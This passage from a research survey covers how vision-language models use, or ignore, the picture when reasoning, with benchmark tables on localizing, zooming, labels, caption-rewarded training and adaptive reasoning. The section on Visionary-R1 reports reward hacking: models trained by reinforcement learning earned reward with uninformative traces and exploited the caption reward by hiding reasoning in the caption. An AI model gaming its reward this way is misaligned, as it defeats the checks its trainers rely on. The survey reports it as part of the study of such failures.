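Reasoning seems to help more when the model can go through the picture piece by piece in words. In the tests by Vo and colleagues, the three models that reason before answering scored 27–44% on altered chess positions, compared with about 9% for the two that don't. On the animals with extra legs, the same three scored below 1%. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. As in the earlier studies of trace length, accuracy first rose with the number of reasoning tokens, to about 40% on some of the questions, and then fell, though the fall may again reflect harder questions producing longer traces.

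*Once Correct, Still Wrong*, a 2026 study of false statements about images, describes three examples that suggest how reasoning can strengthen the habit. In each, a model judged a statement correctly when it answered first but reversed its answer when it reasoned first. In one, the model identified the colorful lanterns in the picture but then began weighing how much they dominated the architecture. In another, it assessed whether a food was typical instead of whether it was there. Three selected examples can't establish how often this happens.

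Sampling several traces may recover some of the lost evidence. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) reports that, on pictures that contradict common sense, the chance of at least one correct answer was 15 to 22 points higher with eight traces than with one. It attributes this to the language prior suppressing evidence the model has, but more attempts also give a model more chances to guess correctly. Vo and colleagues saw a smaller improvement in o4-mini and Sonnet-3.7, from 17.9% for a single answer to 26.6% for at least one correct answer in five. Those models usually repeated the same wrong count.

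### Localizing first

A different change to the procedure works much better on the pig. The model first draws its boxes, and Ding and colleagues then put them into the context before the question, a method they call localize-then-answer. The use rates below are for the edited familiar images at the low budget.

| Model | Direct | Reasoning | Localize first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10.9 | 13.6 | 60.9 |
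| InternVL3.5-8B | 24.6 | 30.4 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 19.6 | not tested | 65.2 |

At the high image budget, localizing first raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the edited images from 8.1% to 29.8%. InternVL's accuracy fell from 10.5% to 7.2%, even though its use rate more than doubled. The results differ because an answer that follows wrong boxes is also wrong, and at that budget Qwen drew the right number of boxes for 43.7% of the edited images, compared with only 13.0% for InternVL. In one of Qwen's failures, the boxes miss a leg of an edited bird and the answer gives the same low count.

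The harm is clearer on BEAF, where localizing first lowered Qwen's accuracy on questions about removed objects from 82.1% to 70.9%. The model sometimes drew a box where the object used to be, which the researchers call a ghost box. In those cases, it was right 46.7% of the time when it answered directly, but with the box in its context it always said "yes", which was wrong. Its use rate on BEAF was nevertheless 99.7%, because the measure scores whether the answer changes in line with the boxes, regardless of whether the boxes are correct.

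It is also unclear how much localizing first makes the model use the picture when it answers. The context now contains a list of coordinates, and the model only has to count its five entries to get the pig right. Models readily follow written evidence, as Zhang's experiments with fixed rationales showed. The boxes came from the image, so the final answer depends on it indirectly, but the model may have swapped one text shortcut for a more accurate one. This matters for claims about visual grounding, though hardly for a user who just wants the right number of legs.

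This might explain why Vo and colleagues' prompt, which told the models to locate the legs and then count them, had so little effect. The models could write that they had located the legs without writing anything that contradicted the answer "four". However, the two experiments used different models, and nobody has compared the two prompts directly.

Boxes from an outside source do not always help. Sun, Tu and colleagues (*Seeing What Is Actually There*, 2026) gave models edited pictures with the relevant region outlined, cropped or enlarged. People had checked the regions for the non-medical pictures. The crops and enlargements helped the closed models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but had weak or negative average effects on several open ones. The test was harsh because the prompts deliberately reminded the models of the usual answer. Still, a correct box can show a model where to look without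 changing its habitual answer. Models specially trained to point at objects or zoom in are a separate case.

### The picture itself triggers the habit

Qwen's use rate on the edited pictures was 10.9%, even though replacing them with a plain gray image changed 94.6% of its answers. Judged by a blank-image test alone, the model would appear to depend heavily on the picture.

Both figures can be right because the model needs the picture to recognize the pig. With no image, the question "How many legs does this animal have?" doesn't identify an animal, and Qwen gave the familiar count for only 16.6% of the edited items, compared with 75.9% with the image. Adding a leg usually doesn't change the answer because the model still recognizes the pig and gives the familiar count from habit.

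This also complicates the idea of a language prior. The expectation may well come from training text, but here a coarse visual cue, the overall look of a pig, activates it. In *CounterCount*, replacing the animal's name in the question with a generic word ("parrot" with "animal") barely changed accuracy. Alzahrani and colleagues also blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which raised accuracy on edited pictures by 4.3 points. The blur couldn't fully hide the subject, since a feathered leg still looks like a bird's.

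Vo and colleagues saw a larger effect when they removed or changed the backgrounds of their images. Average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of habitual answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. For the animals, they cropped the picture to the lower half, which hides most of the pig and makes the legs easier to find. The gain therefore comes partly from reducing the cues that prompt the habitual answer and partly from directing the model to the evidence.

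Some researchers look for the override inside the network. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses recolored objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asks either what color the object is or what color it usually is. Ding and colleagues cite it as finding attention heads in the late layers that let stored knowledge override the image. That would fit a model that draws boxes around five legs but answers "4", though the second strawberry question explicitly asks for the stored answer.

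### Matching extra computation to the failure

If the probes show which stage failed, they can also show what kind of extra computation to buy. Ding and colleagues approximate the quality of an answer as

Q ≈ min(See, Think) × Use

and spend more on whichever of seeing and thinking is weaker. A question with wrong boxes gets more visual tokens. A question that the model can't answer from a correct description gets step-by-step reasoning.

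On the BEAF subset, this rule gave Qwen 86.3% accuracy with an average of 440 tokens per question, while the best single setting for all questions gave 86.5% with 1,057. On MathVerse, the rule reached 72.0% with 4,925 tokens, while using both kinds of extra computation on every question reached 75.0% with 9,484. The diagnosis contributes something, because assigning the same mix of settings to MathVerse questions at random gave only 63.7%. But reasoning on every question at the low image budget gave 72.5%, slightly more than the rule.

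These figures also overstate how well the rule would work in practice. The rule uses the answer key to decide whether a probe succeeded, and the token counts exclude the probes. A deployed system would have to predict the failure instead. The researchers' predictor, which used signals such as the model's uncertainty about its first answer token, had an AUC (0.5 is chance) of 0.83 for bad boxes on BEAF and 0.60 for failed thinking on MathVerse.

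The rule doesn't help with the pig, because neither more pixels nor more reasoning addresses the model's failure to use what it sees. On the edited images, the rule scored 7.5%, below the 10.8% from applying both more pixels and more reasoning in every case. The rule could not choose to localize first, and adding that option would require knowing in advance when to trust the boxes.

### Several cars and one answer

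Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Enough*, study a related failure. When asked "What color is the car?" about a photograph of several cars of different colors, the model can list every car and its color, then answer with the color of just one. They call this a process failure, meaning that the evidence is in the model's description but does not constrain its answer. In a perceptual failure, the evidence is missing from the description.

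When prompted normally, five models almost always gave a single answer to questions that could refer to more than one thing in the picture. GPT-5.4-mini never listed the alternatives or asked for clarification. It did so in 45.1% of cases when prompted to describe the candidates first, but in only 0.7% when the candidates were marked on the picture. The rate rose to 88.8% when the marks were combined with instructions to inspect the candidates, judge whether the question clearly meant one of them, and then decide how to respond. The models still answered at least 99% of questions correctly when there was only one candidate, so they weren't simply asking for clarification every time.

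The comparison with the pig is imperfect because "4" is wrong for a five-legged pig, while someone who asks about "the car" may well mean the most prominent one. The procedure probably helped partly by telling the model that it could list the alternatives.

Dai and colleagues did test step-by-step reasoning, but on different questions, which asked what stage of an activity a photograph shows. Accuracy was 40.3% with the ordinary prompt and 46.6% with the best of five reasoning prompts. This modest gain is somewhat overstated because they picked the best prompt separately for each kind of activity. Accuracy reached 73.4% when the prompt also told the model which two stages to distinguish and what evidence to check. They used no counterfactual pairs, so the result doesn't show whether reasoning made the answers depend more on the image.

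### When the answer should flip

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VisualFLIP*, used pairs on a larger scale (they are not the team behind the survey of multimodal chain of thought). Their 687 pairs keep the question fixed and change a count, an attribute, a position or a rule so that the right answer changes. They report the share of pairs with both answers right, and a collapse rate:

collapse rate = (pairs with at least one right answer and the same answer to both images) / (pairs with at least one right answer)

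A model that answers "4" for both the normal and the edited pig would add to the collapse rate, because it answers correctly for the normal one.

| Model | Both images right | Collapse rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.6 | 52.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.2 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.6 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2 | 7.3 |

The stronger models evidently change their answers much more often when the evidence changes. But *VisualFLIP* doesn't test step-by-step prompting. It uses a single prompt that requires the answer on the first line and forbids written reasoning, but allows internal thinking. The researchers ran GPT-5-mini and Grok 4.3 with full hidden reasoning and the others at a low default setting, so we can't use the scores to separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between the models.

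The collapse rate also doesn't show why an answer stayed the same. A model that boxes the fifth leg and ignores it gets the same score as one that never notices it. Most of the pairs are computer-generated puzzles without a familiar answer like "a pig has four legs", so many collapses may be failures to see a small change. The use rate is more informative here because calculating it starts with checking the boxes.

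*VisualFLIP* does have a useful control that the use rate lacks. Zhu and colleagues also made edits of similar size to irrelevant parts of the images, which should not change the answer. GPT-5-mini changed its answer in 40% of these cases and Qwen3.6-Plus in 2%. If a model often changes its answer after irrelevant edits, a changed answer is weak evidence that it followed anything in the picture. This instability could also inflate a use rate, especially a low one.

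A habitual answer can form within a single conversation. When the edited image followed the original in the same chat, Qwen3.6-Plus repeated its earlier answer in 39.2% of the relevant cases, compared with a collapse rate of 6.8% when it received the images separately. The two rates have slightly different denominators, but the gap is large. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed, with 11.4% in the same chat and 10.1% separately.

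## Prompts, tools and training that send the model back to the image

A plain step-by-step prompt doesn't identify the part of the picture that matters or give the model a better view of it. Researchers have tried to do both with marks on the picture, more specific instructions, image tools and extra training. Most report higher accuracy, but it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from better use of the picture, because these methods usually also add text, computation or training data that could raise scores by themselves.

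### Labels on the picture

The largest gain is in counting the sides of a shape. In *Forgotten Polygons*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2025) put a letter or number next to each side, then compared a direct question with a step-by-step prompt that referred to the labels, which they call visually cued chain-of-thought prompting. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on a heptagon and on an unfamiliar shape, an arrow on top of a plus sign. When the shape had no labels, they used an ordinary step-by-step prompt.

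| Labels | Heptagon, direct | Heptagon, step by step | Arrow on plus, direct | Arrow on plus, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 41 | 0 | 1 |
| Random letters | 7 | 93 | 3 | 96 |
| Random numbers | 31 | 100 | 3 | 77 |
| Letters in order | 59 | 100 | 14 | 99 |
| Numbers in order | 43 | 100 | 88 | 99 |

The paper's headline result is the rise from 7% to 93% with random letters. Its abstract calls the shape an irregular polygon, but the experiment used a regular heptagon.

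To count sides, a model has to tell them apart and keep track of which ones it has counted. Writing "side one, side two" doesn't tie either phrase to a particular line. If each side has a different letter next to it, the model can list the letters and count them. Labels alone weren't enough, since random letters made GPT-4o's direct answers worse. Dai and colleagues also found that marking the candidates in a picture had almost no effect until the prompt told the model to inspect them.

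Labels may also make up for a weak encoder. For each shape, Rudman and colleagues found the 20 images that LLaVA-OneVision's encoder represented most similarly. For triangles, 99.1% of these neighbors were also triangles, but for heptagons only 41.1% were heptagons. If the encoder barely distinguishes a heptagon from a hexagon, reasoning has little visual information to draw on, but letters may be easier to read. However, the model may be counting letters instead of sides, so a missing label would probably lead to a wrong count. If the labels are numbers in order, the last one gives the answer.

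Another weakness of the heptagon test is that the right answer is always 7. Qwen2-VL went from 0% to 99% on unlabeled heptagons with the ordinary step-by-step prompt, possibly because it swapped one default answer for another. It scored 0% on the unlabeled arrow and plus with both prompts. None of the three open models scored above 2% on that shape with random letters, so the method also needs a model that can reliably read and list the labels.

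A fairer test used MathVerse, where many diagrams are already labelled with letters and angles. The cued prompt told the model to list the shapes, letters and numbers and work out how they relate before answering. Five models averaged 39.5% with direct answering, 41.5% with MathVerse's own reasoning prompt and 45.3% with the cued prompt. The gain of about 4 points over MathVerse's prompt is a more realistic guide to the benefit of cueing than the heptagon result.

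### Scene graphs and plans

Some methods from before 2025 changed only the order of the steps and are now mostly of historical interest. In compositional chain of thought, the model first writes a scene graph, a structured list of the objects in the picture, their attributes and their relationships, and then uses it to answer. This is a stricter form of describe-then-answer prompting and has the same problem, since the reasoning may miss anything the list leaves out.

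Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking Before Looking*, considered such templates too inflexible. They had the model write a list of steps from the question alone, to keep a familiar-looking picture from shaping the plan. The model then follows those steps with the picture but without the original question. Finally, it answers using the picture, the question and its own notes. In one of their examples, ordinary step-by-step prompting leads the model to "recognize" a well-known circle illusion that isn't there.

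GPT-4o mini scored 44.6% on MMVP, a hallucination benchmark, when it answered directly, 44.3% with ordinary reasoning and 52.0% with a plan. Zheng and colleagues report a 16.59% improvement, measured relative to the direct score. Across five benchmarks, the model averaged about 59%, 60% and 64%, respectively. The improvement may not come entirely from planning first, because the model is also told to reconsider its notes in the last step. When the model writes a plan without seeing the picture, it also can't include anything unusual about that picture.

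### Checking each claim

*CoRGI* (Yi and Shang, 2026) adds a second look at the image after the model has finished reasoning. It splits the reasoning trace into sentences and uses a small classifier to decide which ones need visual evidence. For each of these, an object detector called Grounding DINO finds the relevant region, and a multimodal model describes what is there. The model then answers from the question, its original reasoning and the new descriptions. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

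| Benchmark | Direct | Reasoning | Reasoning with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCR (everyday scenes) | 63.0 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| ScienceQA | 81.2 | 82.7 | 82.8 |
| MMMU | 46.6 | 47.3 | 48.7 |
| MathVista | 61.3 | 60.2 | 62.2 |
| HallusionBench | 60.3 | 57.2 | 61.2 |

Yi and Shang emphasize the gains over direct answering, which combine the effects of reasoning and the checks. Compared with ordinary reasoning, the checks add about 2 points on average across the three models tested. For Qwen, the checks help most on the three benchmarks where reasoning had lowered accuracy. They seem to recover accuracy lost through reasoning more than they improve on direct answers.

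Checking too many sentences can lower a model's score. When the researchers checked every sentence, including those that didn't need the picture, Qwen's VCR score fell to 61.4%, almost the same as with no checks.

CoRGI also never rewrites the reasoning, so a false sentence stays in the input next to the evidence against it. If the same model writes the reasoning and describes the region, it may repeat its mistake, especially because the prompt for the description includes the claim.

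### Zooming in

A zoom tool lets the model enlarge part of an image while it is still reasoning. OpenAI called this "thinking with images" in 2025, and DeepEyesV2 is an open example. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) describes a typical setup, in which the model writes a tool request with the coordinates of a box, and the software crops that region and returns it as a new image. The model can then answer or zoom again, including into an earlier crop. Because the encoder processes the enlarged region separately, the crop can add detail that the model could not get by rereading the original visual tokens.

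In October 2026, Chen, Chen and colleagues compared several such models in *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought*, combining published scores with results from their own tests. Like V*, the two HRBench tests consist of questions about small details in large pictures. Vision-R1 reasons only in text, and L2T is the researchers' own model.

| Model | V* | HRBench 4K | HRBench 8K | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
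| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76.4 | 68.4 | 64.6 | 68.2 |
| Vision-R1-7B | 80.6 | 75.6 | 70.5 | 72.1 |
| DeepEyesV2 | 81.8 | 77.9 | 73.8 | 70.1 |
| L2T-7B | 83.8 | 75.2 | 72.7 | 72.9 |

DeepEyesV2 beats Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 5 to 10 points on the small-detail tests. Vision-R1, which has no zoom tool, achieves 64% to 78% of that gain. DeepEyesV2 and Vision-R1 were trained differently, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the tool, but it suggests that a good part of the improvement could come from training instead of zooming.

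Asking only whether a crop "helped" can give a misleading answer. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro and human annotators judged whether each crop was beneficial, but their instructions included the correct answer. *R²* (2026) is stricter. Its annotator isn't given the correct answer and has to decide whether a careful reader could already have made out the detail in the original picture, in which case even a crop of the right region is redundant.

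*VisualNeedle* (2026) provides stronger evidence by replacing the crops. The model chose where to zoom but received a black, blurred or pixelated image. Accuracy fell substantially, and random crops from the picture didn't reproduce the benefit of the requested ones. An extra turn or image therefore can't explain the gain, which depends on the detail in the requested region.

A crop might still help mainly by repeating what the encoder had already captured. To test this, *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) took zooms that were known to have helped and replaced the enlarged crop in the sequence with the region's original visual tokens. This was enough in only the smallest group of cases, so most of the helpful zooms did more than repeat earlier information. However, the paper also notes that two other methods report gains from reusing information from the first pass, and that enlarging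 the whole picture without adding real detail also changes many answers. Some of the benefit may come from how the encoder divides the picture into patches.

A zoom can fail because the model picks the wrong region, or because it picks the right one but doesn't use it. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) helps separate the two by comparing the model's answer from the whole picture with its answer when a correct crop is added. If the correct crop doesn't help, a better search won't either. This seems to be the case with Sun and colleagues' altered pictures, where correct crops often didn't help open models.

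Zooming is also slow, because the model has to write the request, wait for the crop and process another image. Chen and colleagues trained L2T to generate visual tokens itself instead of calling a tool. It ran 3.6 times as fast as DeepEyesV2 on HRBench 8K and 1.7 to 1.9 times as fast on two other benchmarks. Its average accuracy over eight benchmarks was also higher, at 63.9% against 61.6%, but DeepEyesV2 did better on both HRBench tests, as one would expect if L2T's tokens can't add new detail from the picture. Replacing those tokens with meaningless ones in the first stage of training lowered average accuracy by less than 1 point, so most of L2T's performance doesn't depend on what the tokens represent.

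### Blurred and noisy pictures

A crop is less useful when the model can't tell where to look. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile*, tested this with two small, older models. In their version of visual chain of thought, the model draws one box and then answers from the whole picture and the crop. They added noise, blur, low contrast and adversarial changes (small alterations designed to mislead the encoder), and measured

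relative drop = (accuracy on clean images − accuracy on corrupted images) / accuracy on clean images

Corrupting the images reduced accuracy by an average of 26.3% with visual chain of thought and 18.6% with direct answering. The drop was larger with visual chain of thought in 70 of 96 comparisons, but visual chain of thought was still more accurate on the corrupted images in 79. For example, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 33% of questions about clean receipts correctly with a crop and 9% without one. Low contrast reduced these scores to 21.5% and 8.3%, so the crop was still the better choice despite a much larger relative drop.

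Some of this fragility may even be a good sign, since a model that was mostly guessing has little accuracy to lose. The researchers attribute the drop to bad crops, because accuracy fell more when the model's boxes overlapped less with the correct regions. This is plausible, but heavy corruption could independently lower accuracy and make the boxes worse. Adding crops from Grounding DINO raised accuracy on corrupted images by 6% on average, which supports their explanation, though extra crops might also help with clean images.

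The individual comparisons are noisy. On CUB, a set of bird photographs, every score is a multiple of 2%, which suggests there were only 50 questions. Corruption also often appears to improve the direct answers. The study has no text-only reasoning condition, so it doesn't show that cropping is more fragile than reasoning in words.

### Training that rewards descriptions

Reinforcement learning can itself teach a model to take shortcuts. In *Visionary-R1*, Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers in the right format. The model could earn the reward on easy training questions with a short, uninformative trace, and it then did badly on harder questions. In one test, it had to count the shipments of exactly 56 boxes in a stem-and-leaf plot (a table that splits each number into its digits). It wrote that it needed to look for 56 and answered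 1, although the plot has no 56.

Xia and colleagues' remedy is to make the model write a detailed caption before it reasons. The language part of the model then tries to answer the question from the caption alone, and a caption that leads to the right answer earns an extra reward:

R = R_accuracy + R_format + 0.1·R_caption

With this training, the model lists every value in the plot and correctly answers 0. The table shows the effect of each addition. The researchers trained on charts for the first two benchmarks and on everyday scenes for the other two.

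| Benchmark | No extra training | GRPO | GRPO with captions | GRPO with captions and caption reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 61.5 | 59.0 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| MathVision | 19.1 | 18.2 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| MMStar | 52.4 | 54.2 | 60.4 | 62.9 |
| MMBench | 82.1 | 82.6 | 85.5 | 87.6 |

Requiring a caption accounts for more than half of the gain over plain GRPO, and the reward adds another 2 to 3 points. Xia and colleagues conclude from the short traces and the poor results on new questions that plain GRPO leads the model to ignore the image. Blank images or counterfactual pairs would have tested this claim more directly.

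The caption reward also creates a loophole, because a caption can contain the answer. The researchers told the judging model to reject captions that included reasoning or conclusions. But when the penalty for drifting away from the original model was weak, the trained model sometimes put a short chain of reasoning in the caption and left the reasoning section empty. A stronger constant penalty made the training collapse, and the model wrote long, meaningless text. In both cases, accuracy on MathVista ended slightly below that of the untrained model. Starting with the strong penalty and gradually reducing it solved the problem.

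It isn't obvious that the model itself should describe the picture. In *VTPerception-R1*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the team behind *See, Think, Use*) compared several ways of drawing a model's attention to the picture without any training. One added notes about the picture to the prompt. The others told the model to describe the picture first or just to "carefully observe the image". The averages below cover four benchmarks.

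| Condition | 7B, MMMU | 7B, average | 32B, MMMU | 32B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 46.9 | 35.8 | 60.6 | 44.8 |
| Notes supplied | 48.3 | 36.6 | 62.3 | 46.5 |
| Describe first | 44.0 | 34.9 | 61.3 | 45.3 |
| "Carefully observe" | 47.7 | 36.2 | 60.7 | 44.8 |

Describing the image before answering hurt the smaller Qwen2.5-VL model and slightly helped the larger one. This fits the idea that a weak model makes more errors in its description and then reasons from them. Supplied notes helped both models. The paper claims that smaller models gain the most, but its figures show the larger model gaining about twice as much.

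Ding and colleagues then trained the 7B model to write a short description of what is relevant to the question. One reward measures how many key visual facts from a list the description covers, and another checks whether the reasoning and the answer agree with the description and the question. Accuracy rose from 66.4% to 71.0% on MathVista and from 77.2% to 82.5% on AI2D, a set of science diagrams.

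Better use of images can't explain all of this improvement, because the model's score on a text-only benchmark also rose, from 45.0% to 50.5%. In a smaller experiment, removing the reward for visual facts lowered the average over six benchmarks by 0.6 points, while removing the consistency reward lowered it by 1.3. Getting the model to follow its own description may matter at least as much as making the description more complete.

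### Choosing when to reason

If reasoning helps with some questions and hurts with others, a model could learn when to use it. In *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, Huang, Zhu and Chen (2026) found that, of 1,000 random questions, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking could answer 36.7% correctly without the reasoning stage and 32.1% with neither a description nor reasoning. If the second group is part of the first, only another 4.6% of the questions needed a description but no reasoning.

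They trained models to choose among a direct answer, a description followed by an answer, and a full response with description, reasoning and answer. A right answer earns 1 + f and a wrong one earns −f, where f is 0 for the full response, 0.3 for a description and answer, and 0.5 for a direct answer. If a direct answer is right with probability p, its expected reward is

p(1 + 0.5) − (1 − p)(0.5) = 2p − 0.5

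A full response that is right with probability q earns q on average, so the direct answer wins when p is above (q + 0.5)/2. For a question that the model gets right 90% of the time with full reasoning, it should answer directly if it would be right more than 70% of the time. The rule therefore accepts some loss of accuracy in exchange for shorter answers. (This leaves out two other parts of the reward, which penalize responses over 300 tokens and encourage a mix of formats early in training.)

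The table gives accuracy, with the average number of tokens in parentheses, for the 4-billion-parameter models. The adaptive model started from the instruction-tuned one.

| Benchmark | Reasoning-trained | Instruction-tuned | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCRBench (reading text) | 81.3 (477) | 84.8 (45) | 85.6 (59) |
| TextVQA | 77.5 (501) | 76.3 (52) | 80.3 (64) |
| MMMU | 58.3 (1,332) | 49.1 (833) | 59.8 (129) |
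| MathVista | 45.8 (1,724) | 37.9 (878) | 43.1 (489) |
| MathVision | 40.3 (1,824) | 33.3 (836) | 39.2 (511) |

The adaptive model uses 72% to 90% fewer tokens than the reasoning-trained one on these benchmarks. It is more accurate on the first three and slightly less accurate on the two math tests. On OCRBench, the ordinary instruction-tuned model does almost as well with even fewer tokens, so a user who only needs to read text from pictures gains little from the adaptive training.

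The accuracy comparison is less reliable than the savings. Huang and colleagues report 51.3% on MathVista for the larger Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, while Chen and colleagues list 68.2% for the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The test settings may have held the reasoning-trained models back.

A model in adaptive training can also settle on one format. Without the reward for variety, the model soon answered everything directly. Removing the description-and-answer format lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points, especially on OCRBench.

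Chen and colleagues adjust the length of the reasoning instead. Their training favors shorter correct traces on questions the model usually solves and longer correct traces on questions it usually fails. This shortened the traces by about 12% with almost no change in accuracy.

### Counting, charts and geometry

A plain step-by-step prompt is a poor choice for counting, since it lowered accuracy in Jin and colleagues' broad comparison. A better approach is to have the model draw a box around each object before it answers, and then to check the boxes, because a missing box or a box around nothing will carry over into the count. Labels work well if software can add them, but numbering the objects by hand already gives the count. If the objects are small, zooming in on one part of the picture at a time should help, as long as the parts don't overlap.

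The best way to prompt a model about a chart depends on whether the question needs a calculation. For reading a single value, a direct answer is a sensible default, since reasoning lowered accuracy on ChartQA in Sinha and colleagues' tests. If the axis or legend is hard to read, an enlarged crop is likely to help more than extra reasoning. For a total or a comparison, the model should first list the values it will use, so that the user can check them against the chart. A long general description of the chart is less useful because it may leave out a value the question needs.

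The case for step-by-step prompting is strongest in geometry. The prompt should tell the model to list the labeled points, lengths and angles, and how they relate, before it starts calculating. A reasoning-trained model is probably worth the extra tokens for difficult problems. The user should check the model's reading of the figure before the algebra, because a misread angle can make the answer wrong even when the algebra is valid.
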